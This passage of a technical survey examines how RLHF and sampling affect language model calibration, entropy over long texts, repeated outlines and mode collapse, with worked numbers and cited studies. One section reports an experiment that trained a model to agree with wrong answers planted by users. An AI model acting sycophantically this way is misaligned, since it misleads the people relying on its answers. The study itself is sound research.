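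Sharpening could produce much of the same pattern. If the base model has a confidence of 0.7 on one question and 0.9 on another, the chance that all 12 samples agree on the favoured answer is 1.4% for the first and 28% for the second, so the samples usually include at least one different answer. With two possible answers to each question, raising the probabilities to the power 2.5 increases these chances to 26% and 95%. In about a quarter of cases, both questions then produce 12 identical answers, and no measure based on variation can distinguish them. The chat model's exact probabilities might still rank the two questions correctly. Sampling from several paraphrases of each question would help because it restores some variation.

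A more direct measurement modestly supports the overfitting account. Cox and colleagues calculated how much of the variation among answers came from differences between paraphrases. With two paraphrases of each question, the share was 38% for the chat model and 34% for the base model on TriviaQA, and 32% and 26% on Natural Questions. With six paraphrases, the two models' shares differed by about one percentage point or less. Both models are sensitive to wording, and post-training seems to have made this somewhat worse.

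### Rewarding agreement with the user

RLHF can also make models sycophantic, meaning that they agree with users who are wrong. Learning to endorse false answers might make a model worse at telling which answers are true. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this by rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting and earned 0.2 for a neutral reply, with up to half a point more for words such as "definitely". A control version received supervised fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions.

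Sahoo then measured calibration on 1,000 MMLU questions without planted answers. The ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the version trained to agree. If the training had no effect, a difference at least as large as that between 0.097 and 0.103 would arise by chance 38% of the time. The data don't show the collapse described in the paper's title, and Sahoo acknowledges in the text that the effect is "directional but not statistically significant".

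The experiment was too weak to show that sycophancy is harmless. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, according to Sahoo, and before training it corrected the planted mistake in two of three sample prompts. Training lasted 750 steps, used LoRA and included a KL penalty, so the model may have learned little sycophancy. Sahoo estimates that detecting a difference this small would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions, or a training signal strong enough to raise the ECE by at least 0.02.

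## Long texts: accumulating error, coherence and repeated outlines

The calibration tests described so far score only an answer, even when a model reasons at length before giving it. An essay or a program can run to thousands of tokens, and a well-known argument holds that language models must fail at such lengths. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. A text of n tokens is then correct with probability

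P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

which falls exponentially as n grows. If e is 1%, half of all texts have gone wrong after 69 tokens, and if e is 0.1%, after 693. For half of all 10,000-token texts to be correct, e would have to be about 0.007%.

The argument's best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who worked at Meta when he made it. LeCun (2023) put the formula on a slide for a lecture at MIT. He used the same slide in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), with the conclusion that language models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

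### What the formula assumes

The formula treats errors as independent, an assumption the Harvard slide omits. LeCun acknowledged it in an interview the same month, calling independence "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A version of the slide that PPC Land quotes in *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* includes the assumption. In the interview, LeCun also said that fine-tuning can correct the drift on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask but can never cover the enormous range of other possible prompts.

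*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three doubtful assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

Errors are not independent if some prompts are harder than others. Suppose half of all prompts have an error rate of 0.1% per token and the other half 1.9%, so the average is 1%. After 500 tokens, 61% of the texts on easy prompts and almost none of those on hard prompts are still correct, or 30% overall. The formula with e = 1% gives 0.7%.

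The chain rule gives a version that is exact without independence. Let e_t be the chance that token t ruins a text that was correct up to that point. Then

P(correct) = ∏ (1 − e_t)

This product goes to zero if e_t stays above some fixed positive value, but it can stay above zero if e_t shrinks fast enough, just as a run may never end if the chance of ending shrinks fast enough. So the disagreement is about whether a model's error rate falls as a text goes on.

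Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that it does for most tokens. They cite a measurement by Fang and colleagues, who found that only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. The rest follow from grammar, common phrases and what the text has already established, so they become easier to predict as context accumulates. With k key tokens in a text of n, the probability of a correct text becomes

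P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is a much lower rate on the others. Everything then depends on how fast k grows. The table shows a text of 10,000 tokens with e_key at 1% and e_non at zero.

| Growth of key tokens | Key tokens in the text | P(correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | 900 | 0.01% |
| Square root of the length | 100 | 37% |
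| No more than 50, however long the text | 50 | 61% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect growth like that in the lower two rows because, they argue, even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. The measurement they cite doesn't establish this, because it gives a share of tokens. If that share is the same in longer texts, the decay is still exponential, only slower. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates on the same benchmark.

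They also consider uniform compounding incompatible with the success of majority voting, which raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 percentage points. But wrong answers rarely agree, so the correct answer can win a vote when most solutions contain an error, even if errors compound exactly as LeCun's formula predicts.

The assumption that a model cannot roll back an early error, which *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) repeats, has aged worse than the others. A model cannot delete a token it has written, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. Whether this is enough depends on the task. A correction halfway through a calculation does no harm if only the final answer counts, but a contract with a wrong clause is still defective even if a later passage admits the error.

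Miranda proposes to model recovery as movement between two states, on track and off track. If the chance of an error is e and the chance of recovering is r at each token, a long text ends on track with probability r / (e + r). With e = 1% and r = 10%, that is 91%. Miranda intends the model mainly for systems with a verifier, such as the proof checker Lean, which rejects an invalid step so that the language model can try another. Miranda suggests fitting both curves to success rates at different lengths to see which describes such systems better, but reports no results.

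No single curve is likely to fit every task. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a rate of decline that depends on how strongly a task's output tokens are correlated.

LeCun (2026) leaves the formula out of *World Models*, a lecture from April. In his slides, he says that generative prediction works well for text and acknowledges that AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad. His case against language models now rests on video, sensor readings and other noisy, continuous data. Long, correct proofs are hard to reconcile with a fixed error rate of even 0.1% per token and no recovery, so the formula has failed as a general limit on language models.

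A weaker claim does hold, that a model's distribution over texts diverges further from the human one as the texts get longer. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the data and a model over whole texts is the sum of the divergences at each token. If each token contributes 0.01, a text of 500 tokens contributes 5, and a typical human text is about e^5, or 150, times less likely under the model than in the data. A reply in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that moving away from the training distribution in this sense doesn't stop a text from being coherent and true. The missing probability may have gone to other good texts, so one has to look at what the model writes to find out whether its writing degrades.

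### Entropy along a text

Entropy calibration, unlike semantic calibration, can be measured without judging whether a text is correct. Cao and colleagues compare a model's entropy on its own texts with its log loss on human texts at each token position. The calibration error is the difference between the two, averaged over all positions. The model's texts tend to be incoherent when entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

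Braverman and colleagues introduced the measure in 2020 and found that entropy starts close to log loss, then rises as a model writes. The usual explanation is that a slightly odd token makes the context more unusual, which flattens the next distribution and makes another odd token more likely. In theory, the gap between entropy and log loss can grow in proportion to the square root of the position, so it could double between token 250 and token 1,000.

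Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on base models from four families, with about 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story from an online writing forum or a solution to a programming problem, with 5,000 examples of each kind, and wrote up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss stayed level or fell slightly along the human texts, while entropy kept rising along the models' own texts.

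Larger models were hardly better on prose. The calibration error followed a power law in the number of parameters, with these approximate exponents:

| Model families | Prose: exponent | Prose: error removed by a tenfold larger model | Code: exponent | Code: error removed by a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Pythia | 0.0 | None | −0.2 | 37% |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | −0.13 | 26% | −0.35 | 55% |

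Across all four families, the exponent is around −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. Log loss falls steadily with size, so a larger model predicts the next token of human text better, but it still drifts at nearly the same rate when it generates its own text.

A simple theory may explain this. In it, a model learns by counting m tokens, where the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α. The model writes normally until it produces a token that it saw only once in training. It is then derailed, and every later token comes from a high-entropy distribution. As in LeCun's argument, the model never recovers, so average entropy rises along the text. If normal entropy is 2, derailed entropy is 6 and each token has a 0.05% chance of derailing the model, the average is 2.20 after 100 tokens and 3.57 after 1,000.

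The chance of producing a token seen only once shrinks in proportion to m^(1/α − 1). When α is 1, the exponent is zero and more data doesn't help, because a larger sample keeps bringing in new rare tokens. When α is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3. Cao and colleagues measured α in their three datasets:

| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 |
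| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 |

At an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. The predictions are close to the measured values, but the theory ignores context entirely and three datasets are too few to establish the relationship, as Cao and colleagues say. They suspect the newer model families do better because their developers finish pretraining on cleaner, less varied text, but most of those developers have not published the details.

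These results support part of LeCun's argument. Base models do accumulate error when they sample from their full distribution, and making them larger reduces this only slowly. But the experiment measures entropy rather than the number of mistakes, and it stops at 1,024 tokens.

### What instruction tuning does to entropy

Assistants routinely write long, coherent texts, so something in post-training or sampling must counteract the drift. Cao and colleagues compared the base models with their instruction-tuned versions, excluding Pythia, which has no such version. Instruction tuning lowered the models' entropy on their own texts and raised their log loss on human-written texts. Sampling at a temperature below 1 had the same effects.

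Tuning lowered the largest models' entropy too far. These models predict their own writing better than human writing, like the RLHF policy in the toy example. In Qwen2.5, tuning changed larger models more than smaller ones, but this pattern was not consistent in other model families. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

Since the error is the difference between entropy and log loss, it can reach zero even as log loss gets worse. If a base model has an entropy of 3.0 and a log loss of 2.6, tuning that moves both to 2.8 makes it perfectly entropy-calibrated but worse at predicting human text.

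### Calibration without a higher log loss

Cao and colleagues prove that this cost is avoidable in principle. Braverman and colleagues had already shown that one can calibrate a model's entropy by raising the probability of every whole text to a suitable power and rescaling, without increasing log loss. Rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts, which is far too large to compute. Cao and colleagues replace it with an adjustment to one token at a time:

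p_new(y_t | x, y_<t) ∝ p(y_t | x, y_<t)^(1 + α_t) · exp(−α_t · F(y_t))

Here α_t is an adjustable weight for position t, unrelated to the α of the power law. F is the future entropy, which is the entropy of the rest of the text given that token. A positive α_t sharpens the distribution and penalises tokens that lead to uncertain continuations.

In the original toy model, F is 0.693 after A, because A1 and A2 are equally likely, and 0.325 after B. Suppose α is 0.5 for the first token and zero for the second. Sharpening alone would raise the probability of A from 0.600 to 0.648, even though the text is harder to predict after A. Adding the penalty for future entropy brings it down to 0.604. This is close to the 0.595 we would get by raising the four whole-text probabilities to the power 1.5, an operation that takes too much computation to perform in practice.

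The procedure sets the weights from the last position back to the first, choosing each α_t to minimize log loss on human text. A weight of zero leaves the model unchanged, so log loss cannot rise. At the best α_t, a small change in the weight no longer affects log loss. Cao and colleagues show that this makes the average loss on the complete text the same whether a person or the model writes token t, as long as people wrote everything before it and the model writes everything after it.

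We can therefore replace the human tokens with the model's own, one at a time from the end, without changing the average loss. This average starts as the log loss on human text and ends as the model's entropy, so the two must be equal, apart from errors in estimating F.

Estimating F makes the procedure impractical because it requires a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, each trained on data from repeated sampling. For texts of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 100 million predictors. The proof also depends on these predictors being accurate on new text. Cao and colleagues find this plausible but did not test it.

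The theorem implies that a developer can, in principle, stop entropy from drifting upwards without making the model worse at predicting human text, so preventing drift does not justify a narrow model. But the theorem concerns averages, and a model whose entropy equals its log loss can still write an incoherent essay.

### Repeated outlines in RLHF models

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) looks more closely at what models gain and lose when RLHF makes them more certain. It compares Llama 2 and OLMo, an openly documented model, with RLHF versions of each. These models are now old, and the results are an early look at the question.

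Li and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model does as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The RLHF models had higher perplexity than their base models on all nine collections of text, which included Wikipedia, web pages, news stories and scientific papers, and even instruction data and three sets of conversations with assistants. When both kinds of model were trained further on each collection, the RLHF models still generally did worse.

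The result on web text is expected. The result on conversations is more interesting. A policy that prefers the best reply should put less probability on average replies, which are common in real conversations, even though RLHF is meant to produce good conversation. The failure to catch up after further training is better evidence that some forecasting ability is gone or hard to reach. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning raises log loss in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which agrees with the first part of the result in newer models.

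Perplexity could be higher only because the probabilities are too extreme, even if the model still ranks the tokens correctly. To test this, Li and colleagues counted how many wrong tokens Llama 2 ranked above the right one on LAMBADA, a set of stories in which the task is to predict the final word.

| Model | Exact matches | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 68.4% | 7.6 |
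| RLHF, 7B | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| Base, 70B | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| RLHF, 70B | 66.5% | 8.6 |

Changing the temperature could not repair this, because training had also changed the ranking of the tokens, which temperature never alters. On some multiple-choice tests, by contrast, a single temperature had removed most of the error that RLHF caused.

On text they had generated, the RLHF models gave their most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9. The base models' average was well below 0.7, both on their own text and on text written by people.

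This certainty applied to the kind of text the RLHF models write themselves, but not to human text. On human text, they gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did.

To see what such texts have in common, Li and colleagues drew 100 responses to each of 80 short prompts. They sampled the base models more conservatively than the RLHF models so that both produced a similar share of distinct short phrases. The shares matched only roughly. At 70B, 49% of four-token phrases were distinct for the base model and 44% for its RLHF version, while at 7B the RLHF model had the larger share.

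Despite this, the RLHF models repeated long passages far more often. On average, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60% of the responses to a prompt, and a quarter of the responses shared a passage of 25 tokens, about a sentence. Li and colleagues lined up the responses with software that biologists use to compare DNA sequences. They looked for anchor spans, passages of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same place in at least a fifth of the responses. In the examples they show, the RLHF models' responses share several of these spans in the same order, with different text in between, as if they followed the same outline. The base model's responses to the same prompts had no such structure.

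### Does coherence require predictability?

Li and colleagues suggest that the repeated outlines are useful because a model that writes towards a goal has to rely on what it will write later. For example, an essay should only open by saying it will give three reasons if the model is likely to go on to give three. A base model is trained to preserve all the uncertainty in human text, so it can't rely on much of what it will write later. If a plan depends on ten later choices and each goes as intended with probability 0.7, the whole plan succeeds about 3% of the time. If that probability rises to 0.95, the plan succeeds about 60% of the time.

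On this view, an agent has to make itself predictable to stay coherent, and this makes it worse at predicting everyone else's text. Li and colleagues think some such trade-off is unavoidable for a model of fixed capacity, whatever the training method. Their argument relies partly on compounding errors. They cite work by Dziri and colleagues, which LeCun's slide also cites, for the claim that a base model becomes more likely to go wrong as a text gets longer. Their argument also answers LeCun's complaint that language models can't plan their answers, since an outline that the model reliably follows serves partly as a plan.

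To look for signs of planning inside Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues trained linear predictors to read the next few tokens from the network's internal activity. The predictors worked better on the RLHF model's own text than on the base model's. But as Li and colleagues recognise, predictable text is easier to predict by any method, so the result doesn't show that the model plans ahead.

The rival explanation is that the outlines are a by-product of the reward. If raters or a reward model slightly prefer one way of organising an answer, a small β makes the model almost certain to use it, and sampling noise can narrow the choice even among equally good outlines. Supervised fine-tuning on responses in a uniform style could also contribute, and Li and colleagues describe no control model that had only this stage. Responses overlapped most at the beginning and the end, where one would expect stock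 introductions and conclusions.

Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on reward. A policy that starts from an unpredictable base model has to find good texts in an enormous space, and returning to passages that have earned high rewards is safer than exploring. This would explain why training finds anchor spans, but it would not show that a finished agent needs them.

The two explanations come apart because predictability within a text is different from repetition across texts. If each text follows one recognisable outline, the entropy of a model's texts splits into two parts:

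H(text) = H(outline) + H(text | outline)

Coherence requires the second part to be low, but the first can be high as long as the model keeps to an outline once it has started. Choosing at random among ten good outlines adds log 10, or 2.30, to the model's entropy, which is less than 0.005 per token in a 500-token text. Even a million outlines would add only 0.028 per token. A model could therefore predict its own text almost perfectly after the opening sentences and still give different users very different essays.

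Li and colleagues' best reply is that planning is much easier when a model has to consider only a few possible futures, so a model that concentrates on one outline may execute it better. This is plausible for a small model with limited capacity. It also implies that larger models should need less repetition, if their training is otherwise the same.

The most direct test would be to replace an anchor span halfway through a response with a different but equally sensible passage, then let the model continue. If the spans keep the text coherent, the continuation should become less coherent and the model less certain. If the model produces them only because training rewarded them, the replacement should have little effect on coherence or certainty.

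A second experiment would train several policies on the same reward with different amounts of pressure towards diversity, then compare their coherence on long texts. Self-prediction implies that coherence should suffer when the model stops keeping to predictable continuations. If repetition across responses can fall a lot with no loss of coherence, the repeated outlines were not necessary for coherence. Training on very short answers would also help test the explanation, because a one-sentence reply needs hardly any planning. Repeated wording in those replies would suggest that the reward or the fine-tuning data caused it.

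Some indirect evidence favours the by-product explanation. Cui and colleagues tested a targeted KL penalty that kept entropy far higher than ordinary GRPO did, and the model scored better on mathematics problems that require long solutions. This doesn't settle the matter, because entropy per token is not the same as variety of outlines, but it shows that a model can reason at length without becoming as certain as ordinary training makes it.

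## Sampling from a model after RLHF

The variety of a model's output depends on the sampling settings as well as on training. Most software lets users adjust the token probabilities before each token is sampled. Their settings can make the output less varied, or fail to make it more varied, and either result is easy to mistake for an effect of RLHF.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Sampling at temperature T raises each token probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so they sum to 1. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

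Other settings discard tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds p, so it keeps fewer tokens when the model is more confident. Min-p sampling keeps tokens whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. All three then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

If text is sampled at temperature 1 and no tokens are discarded, the chance of getting a particular text is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Other settings sample from a different distribution, except in special cases such as a cutoff that removes no tokens. The table shows the original toy model under several settings.

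| Text | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5, token by token | Temperature 0.5, whole texts | Top-p with p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.289 | 0.300 |
| A2 | 0.300 | 0.346 | 0.289 | 0.300 |
| B1 | 0.360 | 0.304 | 0.416 | 0.400 |
| B2 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

A temperature of 0.5 squares probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Doing this to the four sequence probabilities makes B1, the most likely text, even more likely. But real software squares and rescales the token probabilities one position at a time, which makes A1 and A2 each more likely than B1.

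The difference comes from the rescaling. Token by token, the probability of a text becomes

p_T(y | x) = p(y | x)^(1/T) / ∏ Z_t, where Z_t = ∑ p(v | x, y_<t)^(1/T)

and the sum in Z_t runs over every token v in the vocabulary. At the first position, Z is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 for all four texts. At the second, it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 after A but 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 after B. The texts that begin with A are divided by a smaller number, so they gain. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, prove that no token-level temperature reproduces the whole-text version unless these divisors are the same along every path.

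Truncation has a similar side effect. With p = 0.85, top-p sampling removes B2 and gives all of its probability to B1, because it rescales only the continuations of B. Deleting B2 from the list of whole texts and rescaling the rest would instead raise A1 and A2 to 0.3125 each and B1 to only 0.375.

The gap between the token-by-token and whole-text distributions can be small in practice. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) sampled an RLHF version of Llama 2 7B token by token, under 25 combinations of temperature and truncation method. They then used a procedure that accepts or rejects samples so that the result follows the whole-text distribution, and it accepted over 95% of the samples. In Zenn and Geiping's tests on other models, though, methods that aim at the whole-text distribution reliably found more probable texts than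 low-temperature token sampling did.

### A bias of sampling, not of training

Low temperatures favour tokens that can begin many continuations. Suppose three names are equally likely and each is a single token. At a temperature of 0.5 they stay equally likely. Now suppose the tokeniser splits two of the names so that they begin with the same token. The two possible first tokens then have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, which become 0.2 and 0.8 at a temperature of 0.5. The third name falls to 0.2 and the two that share a first token rise to 0.4 each, although all three are still equally likely at a temperature of 1. Short tokens tend to begin more words than long ones, so low temperatures tend to favour short tokens. Temperatures above 1 have the opposite bias.

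The usual reinforcement learning objective does not favour strengthening this bias. If training samples come from the full distribution at temperature 1 and the reward depends on the complete text, the average reward is the same however the tokeniser splits the texts. Token boundaries can still matter indirectly, by affecting which texts the policy explores and which changes the network learns easily. RLHF narrows a policy for other reasons, including small differences in reward and sampling noise during training.

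RLHF narrows a model's output distribution, and sampling at a temperature below 1, such as 0.7, narrows it further. To measure the effect of RLHF alone, a researcher has to sample the model from before and after RLHF at temperature 1 without truncation. Many studies of diversity use top-p sampling with p = 0.9, so a little of the repetition they report comes from the sampler.

### Why a higher temperature does less after RLHF

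On some multiple-choice tests, applying a single temperature removed most of the miscalibration after RLHF. Changing the temperature works less well in open-ended writing, because the model's token distributions often have one near-certain token, a few sensible alternatives with very little probability, and a vast number of nonsensical tokens.

Suppose that at some position the top token has a probability of 0.99, ten good alternatives share almost all the rest, and 10,000 bad tokens each have a probability of one in a billion.

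| Temperature | Top token | Ten good alternatives, total | 10,000 bad tokens, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.00001 |
| 1.4 | 0.929 | 0.067 | 0.003 |
| 1.9 | 0.690 | 0.183 | 0.127 |

At a temperature of 1.4, a text of 100 such tokens would contain about seven good alternatives instead of one, but three in ten texts would also contain a bad token. At 1.9, only 7% of 20-token sentences would be free of bad tokens. The good alternatives start out a thousand times as likely in total as the bad tokens, but are only 1.4 times as likely at a temperature of 1.9, because raising the temperature multiplies the probabilities of the least likely tokens the most, and there are so many of them.

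Raising the temperature after post-training still makes alternative words more common, so *Generative AI mode collapse*, a note on gwern.net, goes too far in calling the setting useless. But a few different words need not change what a text is about.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal account, based on 14 language models. It distinguishes two faults in token distributions. In an order fault, some invalid tokens rank above valid ones, so no cutoff can keep all the valid tokens and exclude all the invalid ones. In a shape fault, the probability falls too steeply from one valid token to the next.

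The second fault limits variety even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose a model has to write random digits, the ten digits are its ten most likely tokens, and each token is a fixed fraction as likely as the one above it. To keep the total probability of non-digits at 1%, that fraction has to be 0.63. The most likely digit is then 63 times as likely as the tenth, and the distribution is only as varied as an even choice among 5.6 digits. The loss compounds with length, so four-digit strings are only as varied as an even choice among about 1,000 of the 10,000 possible strings. A higher temperature would even out the digits, but it would also make non-digits more likely.

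Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that under this kind of decay, any temperature that keeps almost all outputs valid makes variety shrink exponentially with the number of positions that offer a choice. In their experiment with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the trade-off between validity and variety was indeed worse for longer digit strings. They also had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct name a random US state, using a cutoff based on how many tokens were valid at each step, but not which ones. At a suitable temperature, this cutoff achieved full validity and full variety. The model had ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and ordinary cutoffs failed because they didn't fall where the valid tokens ended. On random digits, even the informed cutoff did not achieve both full validity and full variety.

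The paper does not identify which stage of training causes these faults, but they can be severe in current assistants. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered Valparaíso when asked for a random city.

### The dispute over mode collapse

Much of the early discussion of this narrowness goes back to the post *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), which compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the post-trained text-davinci-002. Asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there is no one answer, often with a probability above 99% for each token. When the models were asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight peak at 42, while text-davinci-002's had a strong peak at 97. The narrowness depended on the prompt, since text-davinci-002's probabilities for the numbers became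 much more even when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter.

janus also tried higher temperatures. At 1.4 the replies about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. Until a nonsensical token appeared, they still followed the usual reply. janus concluded that training had done something more complicated than lowering the temperature. Capping the most likely tokens wouldn't repair it either, because some tokens ought to be near-certain, such as the second half of a word.

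The most interesting observation was what janus called attractors. When janus changed some words in the middle of a reply and let the model continue, the text accommodated the change and then usually returned to the same ending, sometimes word for word. The model stayed confident throughout. This informally tests whether repeated outlines keep a text coherent. The model recovered well from the changes, which suggests that the outlines don't, but the evidence comes from only a handful of prompts.

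janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title. janus later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and added a prominent correction. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on samples that people rated highly. The post's remaining evidence against RLHF consisted of examples from other researchers, including a summarisation policy that OpenAI had deliberately over-optimised against a reward model. The policy's summaries followed one template and repeated misspellings such as "postponees".

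A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model did not give 97 an unusually high probability. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the two post-trained models. The reply also argued that the KL penalty should keep a policy's entropy close to the base model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty.

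The argument from the KL penalty is weak. According to the reply itself, the bound on the change in entropy may be too loose to matter, and a small β permits a very narrow policy. Commenters pointed out at the time that the measurements have a different limitation, since next-token entropy can miss repetition at the level of whole texts. A model could have high entropy at every token and still end every story with a wedding, as one RLHF policy was known to do. One commenter found text-davinci-003 much less responsive than text-davinci-002 to requests for different kinds of poem.

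The reply established that fine-tuning without reinforcement learning can produce mode collapse, but it could not rule out RLHF as another cause. An update to the post acknowledged that the GPT-4 report, published soon afterwards, showed an RLHF model giving less calibrated, lower-entropy answers.

### Which stage narrows the output

Models with published checkpoints now allow a better test. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model to continue poems. They turned each continuation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored diversity as one minus the average similarity between embeddings. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO.

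Each stage therefore removed about half of the remaining diversity. Some of the base model's extra diversity may come from incoherent poems, which also differ from one another, so the first drop probably overstates the harm. The second drop is harder to explain this way, because the models before and after it could both follow instructions.

Other model families lose diversity at different stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through the same three stages. Think lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct lost most of it during DPO and some more during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity. The paper suggests that the breadth of the fine-tuning data matters. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion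 in LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently collapse diversity, and that some models' outputs are too varied for their task before fine-tuning.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a study in which Liu attributes the loss of variety to the preference stage. After alignment, for between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions, all the sampled answers to the question had the same meaning. That is not necessarily a fault when a question has one correct answer.

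Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the special markers in an assistant's chat prompt also noticeably restrict what it writes, and that this effect persists at high temperatures. A fair comparison of training stages has to keep the format fixed, which is difficult when one of the models is a base model.

On this evidence, preference training often reduces variety beyond what fine-tuning has already done, but it isn't always the main cause. Most of the direct evidence is about DPO, and there is less on reinforcement learning with a learned reward model.

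### Do people prefer typical text?

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the people who compare responses. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters have this bias, the reward model learns it:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is how good the response really is, and α measures how much raters favour text that the base model finds likely. Putting this reward into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives

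π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good texts, the target distribution is the reference distribution raised to the power γ, which amounts to applying a low temperature to whole texts. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and the toy model's four texts have probabilities 0.289, 0.289, 0.416 and 0.005.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rate correctness and helpfulness separately. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 when they used GLM 4.5.

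This is good evidence that raters tend to prefer typical text, but equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, and raters who reward clear writing would produce a positive α even if they had no preference for familiar text. The estimate also uses log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole text. With β = 0.1, using 0.57 as α in the formula gives γ = 6.7. Dividing it by 100 for a 100-token response gives α = 0.0057 and γ = 1.06, which is hardly any sharpening. The measured bias would contribute to the collapse, but the estimate doesn't establish how much of the collapse it causes.

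Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a prompting method called verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical reply to any request, and the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list. In creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompts. On the poem task, Tulu 3 after DPO kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity with this method, compared with 24% with an ordinary prompt. Training had evidently not erased the alternatives, but had made them hard to sample with ordinary prompts.

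When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states and stated a probability for each, the stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to the relative frequencies of the states' names in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12. The model's sampling probabilities no longer reflected those frequencies.

Much of the gain in variety seems to come from asking for a list, which keeps earlier answers in context so the model can avoid repeating them. Human judges rated the diversity of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. Adding probabilities made a larger difference for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a request for all possible answers and found that verbalized sampling was no better overall. On simple factual questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers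 within 100 attempts when asked for all of them, and 87.2% with verbalized sampling.

### Similarity between different models

Switching between different companies' models won't restore variety if they all produce the same texts. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models once wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page. Min-p sampling at temperature 2 made near-copies rarer, but 61% of response pairs still exceeded 0.8.

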